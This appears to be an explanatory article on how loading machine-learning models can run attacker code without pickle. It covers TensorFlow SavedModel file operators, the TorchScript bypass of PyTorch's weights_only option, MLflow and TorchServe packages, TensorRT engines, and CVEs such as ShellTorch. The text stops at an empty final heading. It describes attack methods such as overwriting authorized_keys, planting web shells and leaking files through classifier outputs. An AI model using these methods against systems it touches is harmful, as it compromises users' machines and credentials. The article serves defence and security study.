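# How loading an AI model can run code without pickle: Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX, remote-code flags, chat templates and model packages

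## What runs when a model is loaded

A trained machine-learning model is usually shared as a folder of files. Someone downloads the folder, often from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site that hosts millions of models, and a library function called a *loader* reads the files and builds a working model in memory. Most of the data in these files, called *model artifacts*, is numbers, but the rest (settings, templates and sometimes Python code) can include instructions that the software opening the files may carry out. If an attacker wrote those instructions, the result can be *arbitrary code execution*, in which commands chosen by the attacker run with the permissions of the person or service that loaded the model.

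### Why numbers need code

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusted. They do nothing by themselves. Software also needs the *architecture*, which specifies the network's layers, the calculation each layer performs and where each weight is used. *Loading models*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers library, describes the architecture as a skeleton and a *checkpoint* as a set of weights that fits it. For example, bert-base-uncased is a checkpoint for the architecture of BERT, an early language model. The loader first builds the model with random weights, then replaces them with the trained weights.

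Software can build a model from a text configuration file only if it already has the code for that architecture. The example in Hugging Face's *Customizing models* is a ResNet, a type of image-recognition network. Its configuration gives the number of blocks at each of four stages (3, 4, 6 and 3) and picks one of two block types, but it doesn't contain the code for those blocks. The library's maintainers supply that code for common architectures. No existing setting covers a new kind of layer, so a researcher who invents one supplies its code as Python files alongside the weights, and an `auto_map` entry in the configuration points the loader to them.

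### A model repository, file by file

vLLM is a program for serving language models. Its document *Integration with Hugging Face* explains what happens when someone starts a model in vLLM, using Alibaba's language model Qwen2-7B as the example.

vLLM looks first for `config.json`, which holds the number of layers, the vocabulary size and similar facts about the architecture. It takes the `model_type` field and checks it against a list of its own. For a type not on that list it calls Transformers, which has a longer list. If that fails too, Transformers turns to `auto_map`, follows the path there to a Python file in the model's repository, and imports it. Importing a Python file runs it, so Transformers takes this last step only if the user started vLLM with the option `--trust_remote_code`. Qwen2-7B never gets that far. Its configuration gives the architecture as `Qwen2ForCausalLM`, and vLLM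 has its own code for that.

The weights come in `model.safetensors` or, for a large model, in several numbered files with an index that maps each parameter to its file. vLLM falls back to PyTorch's older `.bin` files if it finds no safetensors version. A repository may also contain `generation_config.json`, which holds text-generation settings such as how much randomness to use.

The next files are for the *tokenizer*, which splits text into the units a language model works on. Hugging Face lists three: `tokenizer.json` for the vocabulary, `special_tokens_map.json` for markers such as the one that opens a text, and `tokenizer_config.json` for further settings, including the name of the class that should do the processing. vLLM uses Transformers to handle all three.

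A model trained for conversation also needs a *chat template*, a small program in the template language Jinja that turns a list of messages into a single prompt. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same base model but mark the user's turn differently. Either would perform drastically worse with the other's markers, so the template ships with the model. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, it can be a separate file, such as `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in `tokenizer_config.json`, where someone skimming the repository could easily mistake it for an ordinary setting.

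Some repositories include Python files, which Transformers imports through `auto_map`, and some include a list of required packages, usually `requirements.txt`. A package installer such as pip reads that list and downloads the packages. Installing a Python package can run code from it before anyone opens the model.

### Pickle, and why replacing it is not enough

Pickle files are well known for being able to run code when they are opened. Pickle is Python's built-in way of turning objects in memory into bytes and back, and PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, long relied on it for saving models. A pickle file stores the names of the functions it uses, not their code. To load the file, Python imports the module listed with each name and fetches whatever has that name. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that the names can include `eval` and `exec`, which run any text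 as code. Python's developers do not treat this as a bug to fix, and the *pickle* module's documentation warns users to unpickle only trusted data.

Safetensors is a good replacement for pickle for storing weights. Hugging Face designed the format so that a file holds a short header in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) followed by raw numbers, and nothing executable. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that such a file carries no risk of code execution. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit, which found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. But safetensors replaces only the weights file, so the chat template still runs and `config.json` can still point to a Python file.

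*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies model formats in two ways. The first is by how they represent a model. A *code-based* format stores program objects directly, as pickle does, while a *data-based* format describes the model's structure in something like JSON. The second is by how much of the model they store. A *self-contained* format lets a single call restore the whole model, while a *weights-only* format requires the user to get the architecture from somewhere else. The two classifications are independent. For example, PyTorch's restricted loading mode is weights-only and still uses pickle, while Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a self-contained format based on JSON.

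The researchers argue that data-based model formats can still be unsafe, and a comparison of two JSON formats supports them. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, always builds the same kind of structure, so its JSON only supplies values and the library contains all the code. The JSON in a Keras file names classes and functions for the loader to find and call. A JSON parser can read either file safely. The danger arises when the loader turns the parsed text into live Python objects, and it grows with the range of things the loader can build. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws across Keras and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, that let a model file run code.

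A model format can reduce the risk of attack by limiting what a file can express. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, represents a model as a *computation graph*, a network of *operators* (single steps such as a matrix multiplication) with data flowing between them. The operators come from a limited standard set, which gives an attacker fewer operations to exploit. Many legitimate models need operations outside that set, so ONNX lets developers add *custom operators* from extra libraries, whose code users must also trust.

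Weights-only formats avoid the translation problem by leaving out the architecture, but the user then has to find it elsewhere. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) call this shifting trust, since custom layers, preprocessing code and dependencies all have to come separately. A safe weights file gives the user very little protection if they copy the model code from the same stranger.

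### Three questions to ask of any path

The file format determines little about what code runs when a model is loaded, so it is more useful to ask where the code comes from, when it runs and what could stop it.

The code that runs when a model is loaded can be inside the model file. A Keras *Lambda layer*, for instance, is a layer defined by a Python function that the model's author supplies, and the saved model can contain that function in compiled form. Code can also come from elsewhere, as when `auto_map` directs the loader to Python files that it then downloads. In the least obvious case, the attacker supplies only the name of a function already installed on the victim's machine, such as the standard Python function for starting other programs, and the arguments to pass to it. A *scanner*, a tool that inspects model artifacts for malicious content, will find no embedded code in such a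 file.

Some code runs at *load time*, when the loader opens the files, and some runs at *inference time*, when the model receives an input. The difference matters mostly to people testing a model, because someone who loads a suspicious model on a spare machine and sees nothing happen has learned only about load time. The 2025 study by Digregorio and colleagues covered only loading. Their 2026 paper also covers inference and further training, partly because other researchers had by then shown attacks that start when the model makes a prediction.

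Some loaders do nothing to stop code in a model from running. Others require the user's consent, through an option such as `trust_remote_code`, which Hugging Face leaves off by default and advises turning on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. A loader may instead check names against an *allowlist*, which contains the only things permitted, or a *blocklist*, which contains the things forbidden. If a dangerous function was overlooked when the list was written, an allowlist stops it but a blocklist lets it through. The last barrier is *isolation*, which means running the loader in a process, container or virtual machine that holds no secrets and has limited access to files and the network. Isolation limits what hostile code can reach if it runs, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

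### What the attacker can do, and how bad it is

In the usual threat model, which the 2025 study sets out, the attacker has full control of the artifact. The attacker can create a model or alter an existing one, then upload it to a public site disguised as legitimate or send it directly to the victim. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot change its software, settings or loading options. However, the attacker also writes the page that accompanies the model and can use it to ask the reader to turn an option on. Attacks that only corrupt the model's answers are a separate subject.

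Digregorio and colleagues cite three months of monitoring on the Hugging Face Hub that found 91 malicious models. They also report that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious by April 2025. That figure is weaker evidence of attacks because the scanner also flags harmless Lambda layers.

A reported flaw in a loader normally receives a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, a public identifier with a year and a serial number. Its Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score rates its severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much damage follows. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. CVE-2025-1550, a Keras flaw, has a score of 7.3.

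A loading path with no CVE may still be unsafe, because maintainers do not file reports against behaviour they intend. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, is the clearest example. It saves a model as a computation graph, and some TensorFlow operators can read and write files. TensorFlow's security policy equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. It recommends a sandbox and does not count damage done by such models as a vulnerability.

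An attacker who can read or write files through a model can often go on to run code. JFrog, a software-security company, gives the example of a TensorFlow model that overwrites `authorized_keys`, the file that lists the keys allowed to log in to a computer remotely. The attacker adds a key, logs in and can then run anything. The model reaches that file by *path traversal*, using a file path that leads out of the working directory and into the user's private one. Reading files can do comparable harm if the contents can get back to the attacker, and Palo Alto Networks lists stolen credentials and passkeys among the consequences. A file that contains only values can also be dangerous. TensorFlow's developers note that if a program builds a file path from a text value stored in a checkpoint, whoever wrote the checkpoint chooses the file.

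Loading a model can run code through six paths besides pickle that matter in practice. One is the *model package*, which bundles a model with its Python code and a list of libraries to install.

| Path | Where the code comes from | When it runs | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow graphs | Inside the file, as a graph of TensorFlow's own operators | Load time or inference time | Nothing in the loader; the developers advise isolation |
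| Model packages | Inside the package, plus libraries fetched from elsewhere | Installation, load time or inference time | Mainly the user's decision to open the package |
| Code from model repositories | Fetched, as Python files | Load time, then inference time | A consent flag |
| ONNX models | A standard operator set; an extra library for custom operators | Mostly inference time | The limited operator set; the user has to supply any extra library |
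| Keras models | Inside the file (Lambda layers) or named by it | Mostly load time | The `safe_mode` loading option and lists of permitted names |
| Chat templates | Inside the template or tokenizer file | Whenever software formats a conversation | A restricted mode of the Jinja engine, where the software uses it |

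## From 2016: TensorFlow models saved as executable graphs

Google released TensorFlow in 2015 as a library that people mostly used from Python. Companies often want to run a finished model where there is no Python, such as on a phone or in a server written in C++. In 2016 TensorFlow's developers added SavedModel, a format that stores the model's whole computation graph and its weights in a folder. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* explains that software can run such a model without the code that built it. For example, a C++ server can open the folder, pass an image through the graph and return a label. Because the folder contains the graph, the model's author decides which operations the user's machine will carry out.

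An attacker who sends a SavedModel has to build the attack from TensorFlow's own operators, except in Keras Lambda layers, whose Python code Keras can store in the same folder. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), a report by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes two ways of running TensorFlow. In eager mode, TensorFlow carries out each operation as soon as Python reaches it. In graph mode, it first records the operations as a graph and runs them later, and a SavedModel contains only what TensorFlow recorded. TensorFlow's `py_function` operator can call ordinary Python code, but HiddenLayer reports that it works only inside the program that defined the code and that the code isn't saved with the model.

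### What is in the folder

The graph is in `saved_model.pb`, a binary file in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data. The `variables` subfolder holds the weights, and the `assets` subfolder holds any extra files the model needs, such as a vocabulary list.

A program uses the model by calling one of its *signatures*, which are named entry points into the graph with fixed inputs and outputs. The usual one is `serving_default`. A model can have several signatures, such as one that takes a photograph and another that takes a compressed image file.

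Some models need preparation before their first prediction. A text model, for example, often converts words to numbers with a lookup table, which is empty until an operator fills it from the vocabulary file in `assets`. SavedModel lets the author include an initialization step for this, which the loader runs once when it opens the model. Loading even a harmless text model may therefore involve reading a file.

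### From a file operation to running code

TensorFlow has file operators because training data comes from files, and an author can put them into a graph like any others.

A graph that sorts photographs into a thousand categories might start with an operator that resizes the photograph. A long chain of multiplications and additions then turns it into a thousand scores, and the last operator picks the highest. The graph's author could add a short second branch in which one node holds a file path, another holds some text, and both feed into `WriteFile`. This branch doesn't use the photograph or affect the scores.

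TensorFlow would normally skip that branch, because it runs only the operators that the requested output depends on. But a graph can also contain *control dependencies*, links that carry no data and only require one operator to finish before another starts. TensorFlow adds these links automatically when it records a function that writes a file. A user who sends a photograph still gets the right label, but TensorFlow also writes the file. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, a catalogue of dangerous model files, notes that an attack like this need not affect the model's performance.

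HiddenLayer built a minimal version, a model that adds two to its input and also creates a file called `dropped.txt`. An attacker can fill that file with any bytes, including a compiled program.

Writing a file doesn't run it, so the attacker has to pick a file that another program will later run or trust. HiddenLayer suggests the Python files that TensorFlow uses, since Python would run the altered versions the next time it imported them. On a web server, the attacker could replace a page with a *web shell*, which runs commands the attacker sends over the web. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's folder layout, because `MatchingFiles` lists the files that fit a pattern. HiddenLayer wrote a model that uses it to find web pages on the disk and then overwrites each one with a web shell.

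If the process that runs TensorFlow can write only to an empty temporary folder, `WriteFile` still works but there is nothing useful to overwrite.

`ReadFile` loads a file's contents into the graph, but the attacker still needs a way to get them out. In HiddenLayer's simplest test, the model returned the contents of `secret.txt` as its prediction. Many services return only a category, so HiddenLayer also built an image model that leaks a file one byte at a time when it receives particular images. A byte has 256 possible values, so a classifier with a thousand categories can reveal one byte per answer. This works only if the attacker can send images to the model and see the answers, as with a public web service. An attacker who can add an operator that sends data over the network doesn't need that access.

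### What runs on loading and what waits

JFrog lists malicious SavedModel operators as a threat at load time, while Palo Alto Networks lists them as a threat at inference time. Either can be right, because an operator runs whenever its part of the graph runs. JFrog's examples, like HiddenLayer's, put the file operators in the function that makes predictions, so they wouldn't run until someone used the model.

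*TensorFlow SavedModel saved_model_main_op Save/SaveV2 scanner differential PoC*, by the Hugging Face user shiyamganesh, includes a SavedModel with file-writing operations in its initialization step. TensorFlow 2.20.0 created files on disk while loading this model through its C interface, and the model's predictions looked normal. The demonstration writes files but does not run code.

Operators that run at load time make a model harder to inspect safely. JFrog advises printing every `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` in a model along with its inputs, but its sample script starts by loading the model in TensorFlow, so a hostile initialization step could run before the script prints anything. Reading `saved_model.pb` with a Protocol Buffers parser is safer because it shows the operators without running them.

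The inspector then has to look at the file paths. JFrog points out that many legitimate models use `ReadFile`, often to open an input file at a path the user supplies. A path to a system file hardcoded in the graph is much more suspicious.

### Custom operators need a library

A model's author can also use an operator that TensorFlow lacks. The graph contains only the operator's name, settings and connections. The implementation, called a *kernel*, is compiled machine code that TensorFlow looks for among its installed kernels. If the kernel is missing, TensorFlow stops with an error. To run the model, the user must first obtain a native library that contains the kernel and load it into TensorFlow.

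Palo Alto Networks flags any SavedModel that contains a custom operator and warns that attackers can use such operators to inject malicious code. The SavedModel alone can't do this, because the malicious code would be in the operator's native library. That library isn't limited to TensorFlow's operations and can do anything the user running it can do.

### TensorFlow's position

TensorFlow's developers have warned since at least 2019 that an untrusted model amounts to untrusted code. In a November 2019 copy of the security policy, they mentioned that some people allow only a few safe operators. They called this possible in theory but still recommended a sandbox. The version that HiddenLayer quoted in 2023 warned more specifically that TensorFlow may read and write files, use the network and even start other processes while it runs a graph. The current policy no longer mentions allowing only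 some operators.

An operator allowlist would be hard to get right. It would have to exclude file operators that many legitimate models use, and the operators it allowed could still contain bugs. Under TensorFlow's policy, the maintainers treat memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model, so a bug that only a specially built graph can reach doesn't qualify. They ask people who report memory corruption to demonstrate it on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even an allowlist limited to arithmetic operators would therefore rely on code that the maintainers don't promise to defend against hostile graphs.

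HiddenLayer reported its file attacks to Google before publishing them. Google replied that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug, repeated its advice to use a sandbox, and invited HiddenLayer to post the issue publicly on GitHub. HiddenLayer objected that many people would run other people's models without a sandbox. It added that a sandbox often contains something worth attacking, such as training data that a hostile model could copy or corrupt. The second objection is a good reason to give a sandbox only the files that the model needs.

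Isolation matters most for companies that run models for several customers. TensorFlow's ModelServer can run many SavedModels in parallel, and anyone who supplies one can run code inside the service. The policy makes the company responsible for isolating customers from one another. TensorFlow's developers also warn about `tf.train.Server`, a component that lets several machines share a computation. It runs any graph it receives without a login or any checks, so anyone who can reach it over the network can run code on that machine.

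### The search for less obvious operators

A scanner can easily search a graph for the names `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for other TensorFlow functions that could access files or the network. They first found 1,083 *persistent* functions in version 2.15.0, meaning functions that TensorFlow keeps when it saves a model. They then used large language models to analyse what each one can do, and identified five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging. They used 20 of the functions to make five building blocks, which they combined into four complete attacks.

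Digregorio and colleagues, who later ran the published versions of all four, describe them as follows. All of them act at inference time.

| Attack | What the graph does | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| IP exposure | Contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's network address | Nothing |
| File leak | Reads a private file, such as a login key, and sends it to the attacker | Nothing |
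| Code execution | Creates a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library | A Python program has to import that library |
| Shell access | Adds the attacker's key to the list of permitted logins and sends the attacker the victim's username | The machine has to accept remote logins |

Zhu and colleagues tested the attacks against the checks on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, Google's site for sharing models, and against ModelScan, an open-source scanner. None of the three detected any attack. The researchers reported this to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan's developers, and wrote that they were working with them on the problem.

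*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a retest in which scanners gave more warnings. ModelScan flagged the file leak and the shell access because their graphs contain operators that send network requests. Another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all four attacks because their graphs contain operators for saving and restoring weights. Both scanners gave identical warnings about harmless models with the same operators, so Ali and Case did not count the warnings as detections. In 2026, shiyamganesh reported that ModelScan flagged one operator that writes files but missed others that do the same.

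Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, runs a model and records its requests to the operating system. It detected all four attacks, as did a tool by Digregorio and colleagues that also monitors models as they run. These tools have an advantage here because leaking a file requires opening it and contacting a server, whichever operators the attacker chose.

An operator's name doesn't reliably show what it can do. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) gives examples from TensorFlow 2.18.0. The two Palo Alto Networks researchers had a language model search TensorFlow's source code for persistent functions that could access files or the network despite being meant for something else, then checked the results by hand. One function for loading training data can also read other files. A printing function can add text to a file, and a debugging function can send data to another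 computer.

Their two sample attacks are less convincing than their list. One sends a private file to the attacker. The other downloads a malicious program and sets it to run from the user's shell profile, a file of commands that the system runs when a session starts. Both pass data through `py_function`, which HiddenLayer says does not survive saving, so the code as printed would probably fail on a victim's machine. The attacks by Zhu and colleagues are stronger evidence because two other teams have run them and recorded the malicious behaviour.

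### LiteRT on phones

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's format for phones and other small devices. A LiteRT file also contains a computation graph and weights, in a compact layout meant to save memory. Developers can now convert models to LiteRT from PyTorch, Keras and JAX (another Google library), as well as TensorFlow.

According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, LiteRT supports its own core operators and a subset of TensorFlow's, and authors can add custom ones. Like ONNX, it gives an attacker fewer standard operators than SavedModel does. Palo Alto Networks still warns that a LiteRT file can use TensorFlow's `WriteFile` to overwrite files.

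The possible damage depends on the app as well as the file. LiteRT can run TensorFlow's own operators only if the app's developer has included an extra library. Phone operating systems also generally prevent apps from accessing each other's private files. A developer who tests the same model on a laptop doesn't have that protection by default.

### TorchScript and the `weights_only` flaw

Since 2018, PyTorch has had its own format, TorchScript, for running models without Python. A TorchScript archive is a zip file that contains the model's weights and its program, written in a restricted form of Python. PyTorch's TorchScript engine, which runs the program, has more than 2,000 built-in operators, according to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a machine-written summary of a conference talk.

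TorchScript turned out to bypass PyTorch's main defence against malicious pickle files. That defence is the `weights_only` option of `torch.load`, PyTorch's usual loading function. It limits the pickle reader to numerical arrays, simple values and any types that the user has approved. PyTorch's documentation described this option as safe, and PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that it would be on by default from version 2.6.

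Zhou and Song, two engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) that a file could run code even with `weights_only` on. When `torch.load` opens a zip file, it checks whether the contents look like a TorchScript archive and, if they do, passes the file to `torch.jit.load`. In the affected versions, it did this even with `weights_only` on. That setting restricted only the pickle reader, which wasn't used for these files, so TorchScript's engine ran the program without the restriction. An attacker could give a TorchScript archive the name of an ordinary weights file, because `torch.load` checks the file's contents, not its name.

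According to Conference Intel, Zhou and Song found one TorchScript operator that writes files and another that reads them, and achieved code execution in both vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. The new flaw mattered to people who had turned on `weights_only` to protect themselves, since those who loaded files with it off were already exposed to malicious pickle files.

The Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) entry *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. Its source code still recognises TorchScript archives, but `torch.load` now stops with an error on them if `weights_only` is on. Conference Intel notes that some projects specified an older PyTorch version in their own code, which left their users exposed long after the fix was available.

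The fix does not make TorchScript archives safe. A user who turns `weights_only` off, or calls `torch.jit.load` directly, still runs whatever program the archive contains. `weights_only` has since had another flaw, in its restricted pickle reader. According to *CVE-2026-24747* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a crafted weights file could corrupt memory and possibly run code until PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the problem.

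### Status in December 2026

SavedModel still allows code execution by design, but there is little sign that attackers have used it. *Abusing ML model file formats to create malware on AI systems*, a demonstration from Counterfit, a security project at Microsoft's cloud division Azure, put malicious code in a TensorFlow model but reported no real attacks of that kind. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, none of them in a TensorFlow format. However, only about 0.8% of the models, or roughly 1,200 files, were TensorFlow or Keras models. Even if these were malicious as often as the rest, fewer than one malicious file would be expected, so finding none is very weak evidence that attackers use them less often.

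SavedModel is also becoming less common. JFrog calls it a legacy format, and Palo Alto Networks notes that Keras 3 recommends its own `.keras` format. TensorFlow still loads existing SavedModels and runs their file operators.

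## From 2018: Packages that hold a model, its Python code and its dependencies

A SavedModel contains only what TensorFlow can record as a graph, but many models also rely on ordinary Python code. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults might expect monthly incomes with missing values filled in, and the code that prepares this data might exist only on the author's laptop. If a server runs the model without that code, the predictions will be wrong. The server also needs the right library versions, because a model saved with one version may fail or give different answers with another.

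A model package keeps a model, its Python code and its dependencies in one folder or archive, so that a server can recreate the author's setup. The server does this by running the author's code and installing the libraries the author listed. A malicious author can therefore attack the server by using the format as intended.

### An MLflow model, file by file

In 2018, the data company Databricks released MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning experiments and packaging the resulting models. An MLflow model is a folder containing a text file called `MLmodel`. According to Microsoft's documentation, this file is the single source of truth for how to load and use the model.

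A model can have several *flavours*, which are different ways of loading it. A model trained with scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, normally has two. The `sklearn` flavour returns the original scikit-learn object. The `python_function` flavour, or PyFunc, wraps that object in one that has a standard `predict` function, so a server can use it without special code for scikit-learn. MLflow's developers expect every MLflow Python model to be loadable as PyFunc.

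A PyFunc model has one required setting, `loader_module`, which names a Python module. MLflow imports that module and calls its `_load_pyfunc` function with the path to the saved model data. For a scikit-learn model, the module is usually `mlflow.sklearn`, which is part of MLflow. If none of MLflow's own loaders suits a model, its author can write a new one and include it with the model.

The author's Python files go in a code folder. Databricks' *Log model dependencies* suggests this for code that users can't install with a package installer. Before importing the loader module, MLflow puts the folder first in the list of places Python searches for modules. This lets Python find the author's loader, but it also lets a file in the folder replace an installed library with the same name, unless Python has already imported that library. A reviewer who sees the harmless name `mlflow.sklearn` in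 `MLmodel` therefore still has to read the code folder.

MLflow users who don't want to write a loader for a custom model can save the model as a pickled Python object. Since version 2.12.2 they can save a plain Python script instead, which MLflow's *Models From Code* recommends. MLflow runs the script once when the author saves the model, to check that it works, and again whenever someone loads it. A script is much easier to review than a binary pickle file. The format is pickle-free, as MLflow's developers say, but loading a model without reading its script is no safer than loading a pickle.

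MLflow also saves up to three environment files, `conda.yaml`, `python_env.yaml` and `requirements.txt`, which list the libraries the model needs. For a model saved as a script, MLflow builds the list from the script's import statements. An attacker can later add any package to the list, including one they published.

### Installation, import, loading and prediction

Code chosen by the author can run as soon as a package installer processes the environment file. Many Python packages come as *wheels*, ready-built archives that the installer only unpacks. Others come as source code with a build script, which the installer runs. Opening a model with `load_model` in an existing Python session normally installs nothing, and MLflow only warns about mismatched libraries. When MLflow sets up a separate server for a model, it usually prepares the environment from the model's files first.

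When Python imports the loader module, it runs every statement outside a function. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2026) demonstrates this with a loader module that prints a word before MLflow has called `_load_pyfunc`.

MLflow then calls `_load_pyfunc`, which for a custom model leads to `load_context`, a setup function. Databricks explains that `load_context` runs once, while `predict` runs for every request. An attacker could write a `predict` function that behaves normally until a certain date or input, so testing the model on a few examples might not reveal the attack.

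### TorchServe, Triton and installable packages

TorchServe is a program for serving PyTorch models. It takes a single archive that contains the weights and often a *handler*, a Python file that prepares the input, runs the model and formats the answer. The archive can also contain a `requirements.txt`, but TorchServe installs those packages only if the server's operator has enabled this.

NVIDIA's Triton server runs models in many formats, using a separate component called a *backend* for each. Its Python backend runs a file called `model.py` from the model's folder. The model's author can also supply a complete Python environment as a compressed archive. Triton then doesn't need to install anything, but it uses whatever library versions the archive contains, including altered ones.

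Some developers distribute models as ordinary Python packages. The language-processing library spaCy does this with its trained models, which users install with pip. As with any other package, pip also installs the model's dependencies.

These formats all keep the Python code with the model, whereas PyTorch Hub downloads it from GitHub. The problem with NVIDIA's NeMo archives is that their configuration files can name functions to call.

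| Moment | MLflow | TorchServe | Triton's Python backend | Installable package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Build scripts of listed libraries, if MLflow prepares an environment | Build scripts of listed libraries, if the operator allows it | Normally nothing | Build scripts of the package and its dependencies, except for wheels |
| Import | Loader module or model script | Handler file | `model.py` | The package's Python files |
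| Load | `_load_pyfunc` and `load_context` | The handler's `initialize` function | `initialize` | The package's `load` function |
| Prediction | `predict` | The handler's `handle` function | `execute` | Any custom steps in the model |

### Packages of compiled code

A package can also contain machine code, which is harder to inspect than Python. PyTorch's AOTInductor compiles a model ahead of time into a *shared library*, a file of machine code that a running program can load. According to PyTorch's *AOTInductor*, the purpose is to run models on servers without Python. A shared library can run code as soon as a program loads it, before the first prediction, and that code can do anything the program can.

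AOTInductor stores the library in a `.pt2` archive. PyTorch uses the same extension for exported models that contain only a graph and weights, so the extension doesn't show whether a file contains machine code. According to PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment*, one `.pt2` file can hold both AOTInductor's compiled code and engines from NVIDIA's TensorRT.

TensorRT speeds up a model by choosing the fastest available GPU code for each layer, then saves the result as an *engine*. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* equates loading an untrusted engine with running untrusted native code on the GPU and the host computer, and adds that the format has no sandbox. NVIDIA advises developers to load only engines they built themselves or received over a trusted, authenticated channel.

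TensorRT also has a permission setting, but it covers only some of the code in an engine. An engine normally works only with the TensorRT version that built it. A developer can make it work with later versions by including a copy of TensorRT's runtime, which is machine code for the host computer. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* says that users must set `engine_host_code_allowed` to true before loading such an engine, or one with plugins packaged inside. Leaving the setting off doesn't make a stranger's engine safe, because NVIDIA's warning applies to all engines. It is safer to get the model in a format such as ONNX and build the engine locally. Many users have to build the engine locally anyway, since by default it works only on the type of GPU it was built for.

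### ShellTorch

A server that runs Python from model packages needs strict control over who can add one. In July 2023, researchers at Oligo Security told Amazon and Meta, which maintained TorchServe, that the server lacked this control. They named the flaws ShellTorch.

Operators add models to TorchServe through a management interface. Oligo Security found that, by default, this interface accepted connections from other machines without a login. It would also download a model archive from any web address, a flaw tracked as CVE-2023-43654, with a severity score of 9.8. An attacker could make the server download an archive from the attacker's own site, and TorchServe would run the archive's handler when it started the model.

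The researchers also used CVE-2022-1471, a flaw in SnakeYAML, the Java library TorchServe used to read YAML settings files. A malicious YAML file in the archive could make the library run code. Oligo did not discover this flaw, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. The Hacker News (2023) reports a severity score of 9.9 for it.

Oligo told Dark Reading that a simple scan found tens of thousands of exposed addresses, some belonging to Fortune 500 companies (*Critical 'ShellTorch' Flaws Light Up Open Source AI Users, Like Google*). Attackers could have reached these servers, but the scan doesn't show how many they broke into.

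Version 0.8.2 addressed the flaws, according to Dark Reading, and Meta changed the management interface's default settings in October 2023. However, people disagreed about whether the new version had fixed the download flaw. In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, on PyTorch's developer forum, a user called Bruce objected that it only added a warning, and a TorchServe developer replied that it had patched all the major issues. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* states that the update did not resolve CVE-2023-43654, which supports Bruce's objection. The agency told operators to let their servers fetch models only from trusted domains.

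TorchServe's purpose helps explain the disagreement. Its developers could replace a faulty YAML library, but stopping TorchServe from running handlers would have broken it, so they could only help operators restrict where the archives came from. TorchServe's maintainers have since stopped releasing security patches.

### MLflow's dependency and serving flaws

NVD's *CVE-2025-15379* describes a flaw in how MLflow installed a model's dependencies. When MLflow was set to install them into a container's existing Python environment, it copied entries from the model's `python_env.yaml` directly into a shell command. A shell treats some characters as the start of a new command, so an attacker could hide a command in what looked like a library name.

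*CVE-2025-15379* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a severity score of 9.8 and lists MLflow 3.8.2 as the fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-423* (2026) lists 3.8.1, which is probably right, because MLflow's release notes for 3.8.1 include a fix for command injection through malicious model artifacts.

Most attackers gained less than the high score suggests, because a server that installs a model's dependencies usually then loads the model and runs its Python code anyway. The flaw mattered more to a company that had read the model's code and allowed installation only from its own collection of approved packages, because neither precaution would have stopped the hidden command.

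In another flaw, CVE-2026-0596, MLflow put a model's location into a shell command without checking it when serving the model through a program called MLServer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0596* (2026) warns that this could give a user extra permissions if a more privileged service serves models from a folder that the user can write to. Fixing the command would not make that arrangement safe, because the user could still put a model with a hostile loader module in the folder.

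Other MLflow flaws let attackers alter models or files that they shouldn't have been able to touch:

- CVE-2026-2651 let users overwrite each other's models on a shared server, because MLflow didn't check permissions for some uploads. Red Hat (2026) lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version.
- CVE-2026-4137 let other users of the same machine tamper with models in temporary folders. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026), versions before 3.11.0 gave too many users permission to write to those folders.
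- A path traversal flaw in MLflow's tracking server, which stores models and experiment records, let attackers run code on it without logging in. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) links to a fix that MLflow included in version 3.8.0.

### A flaw or a feature?

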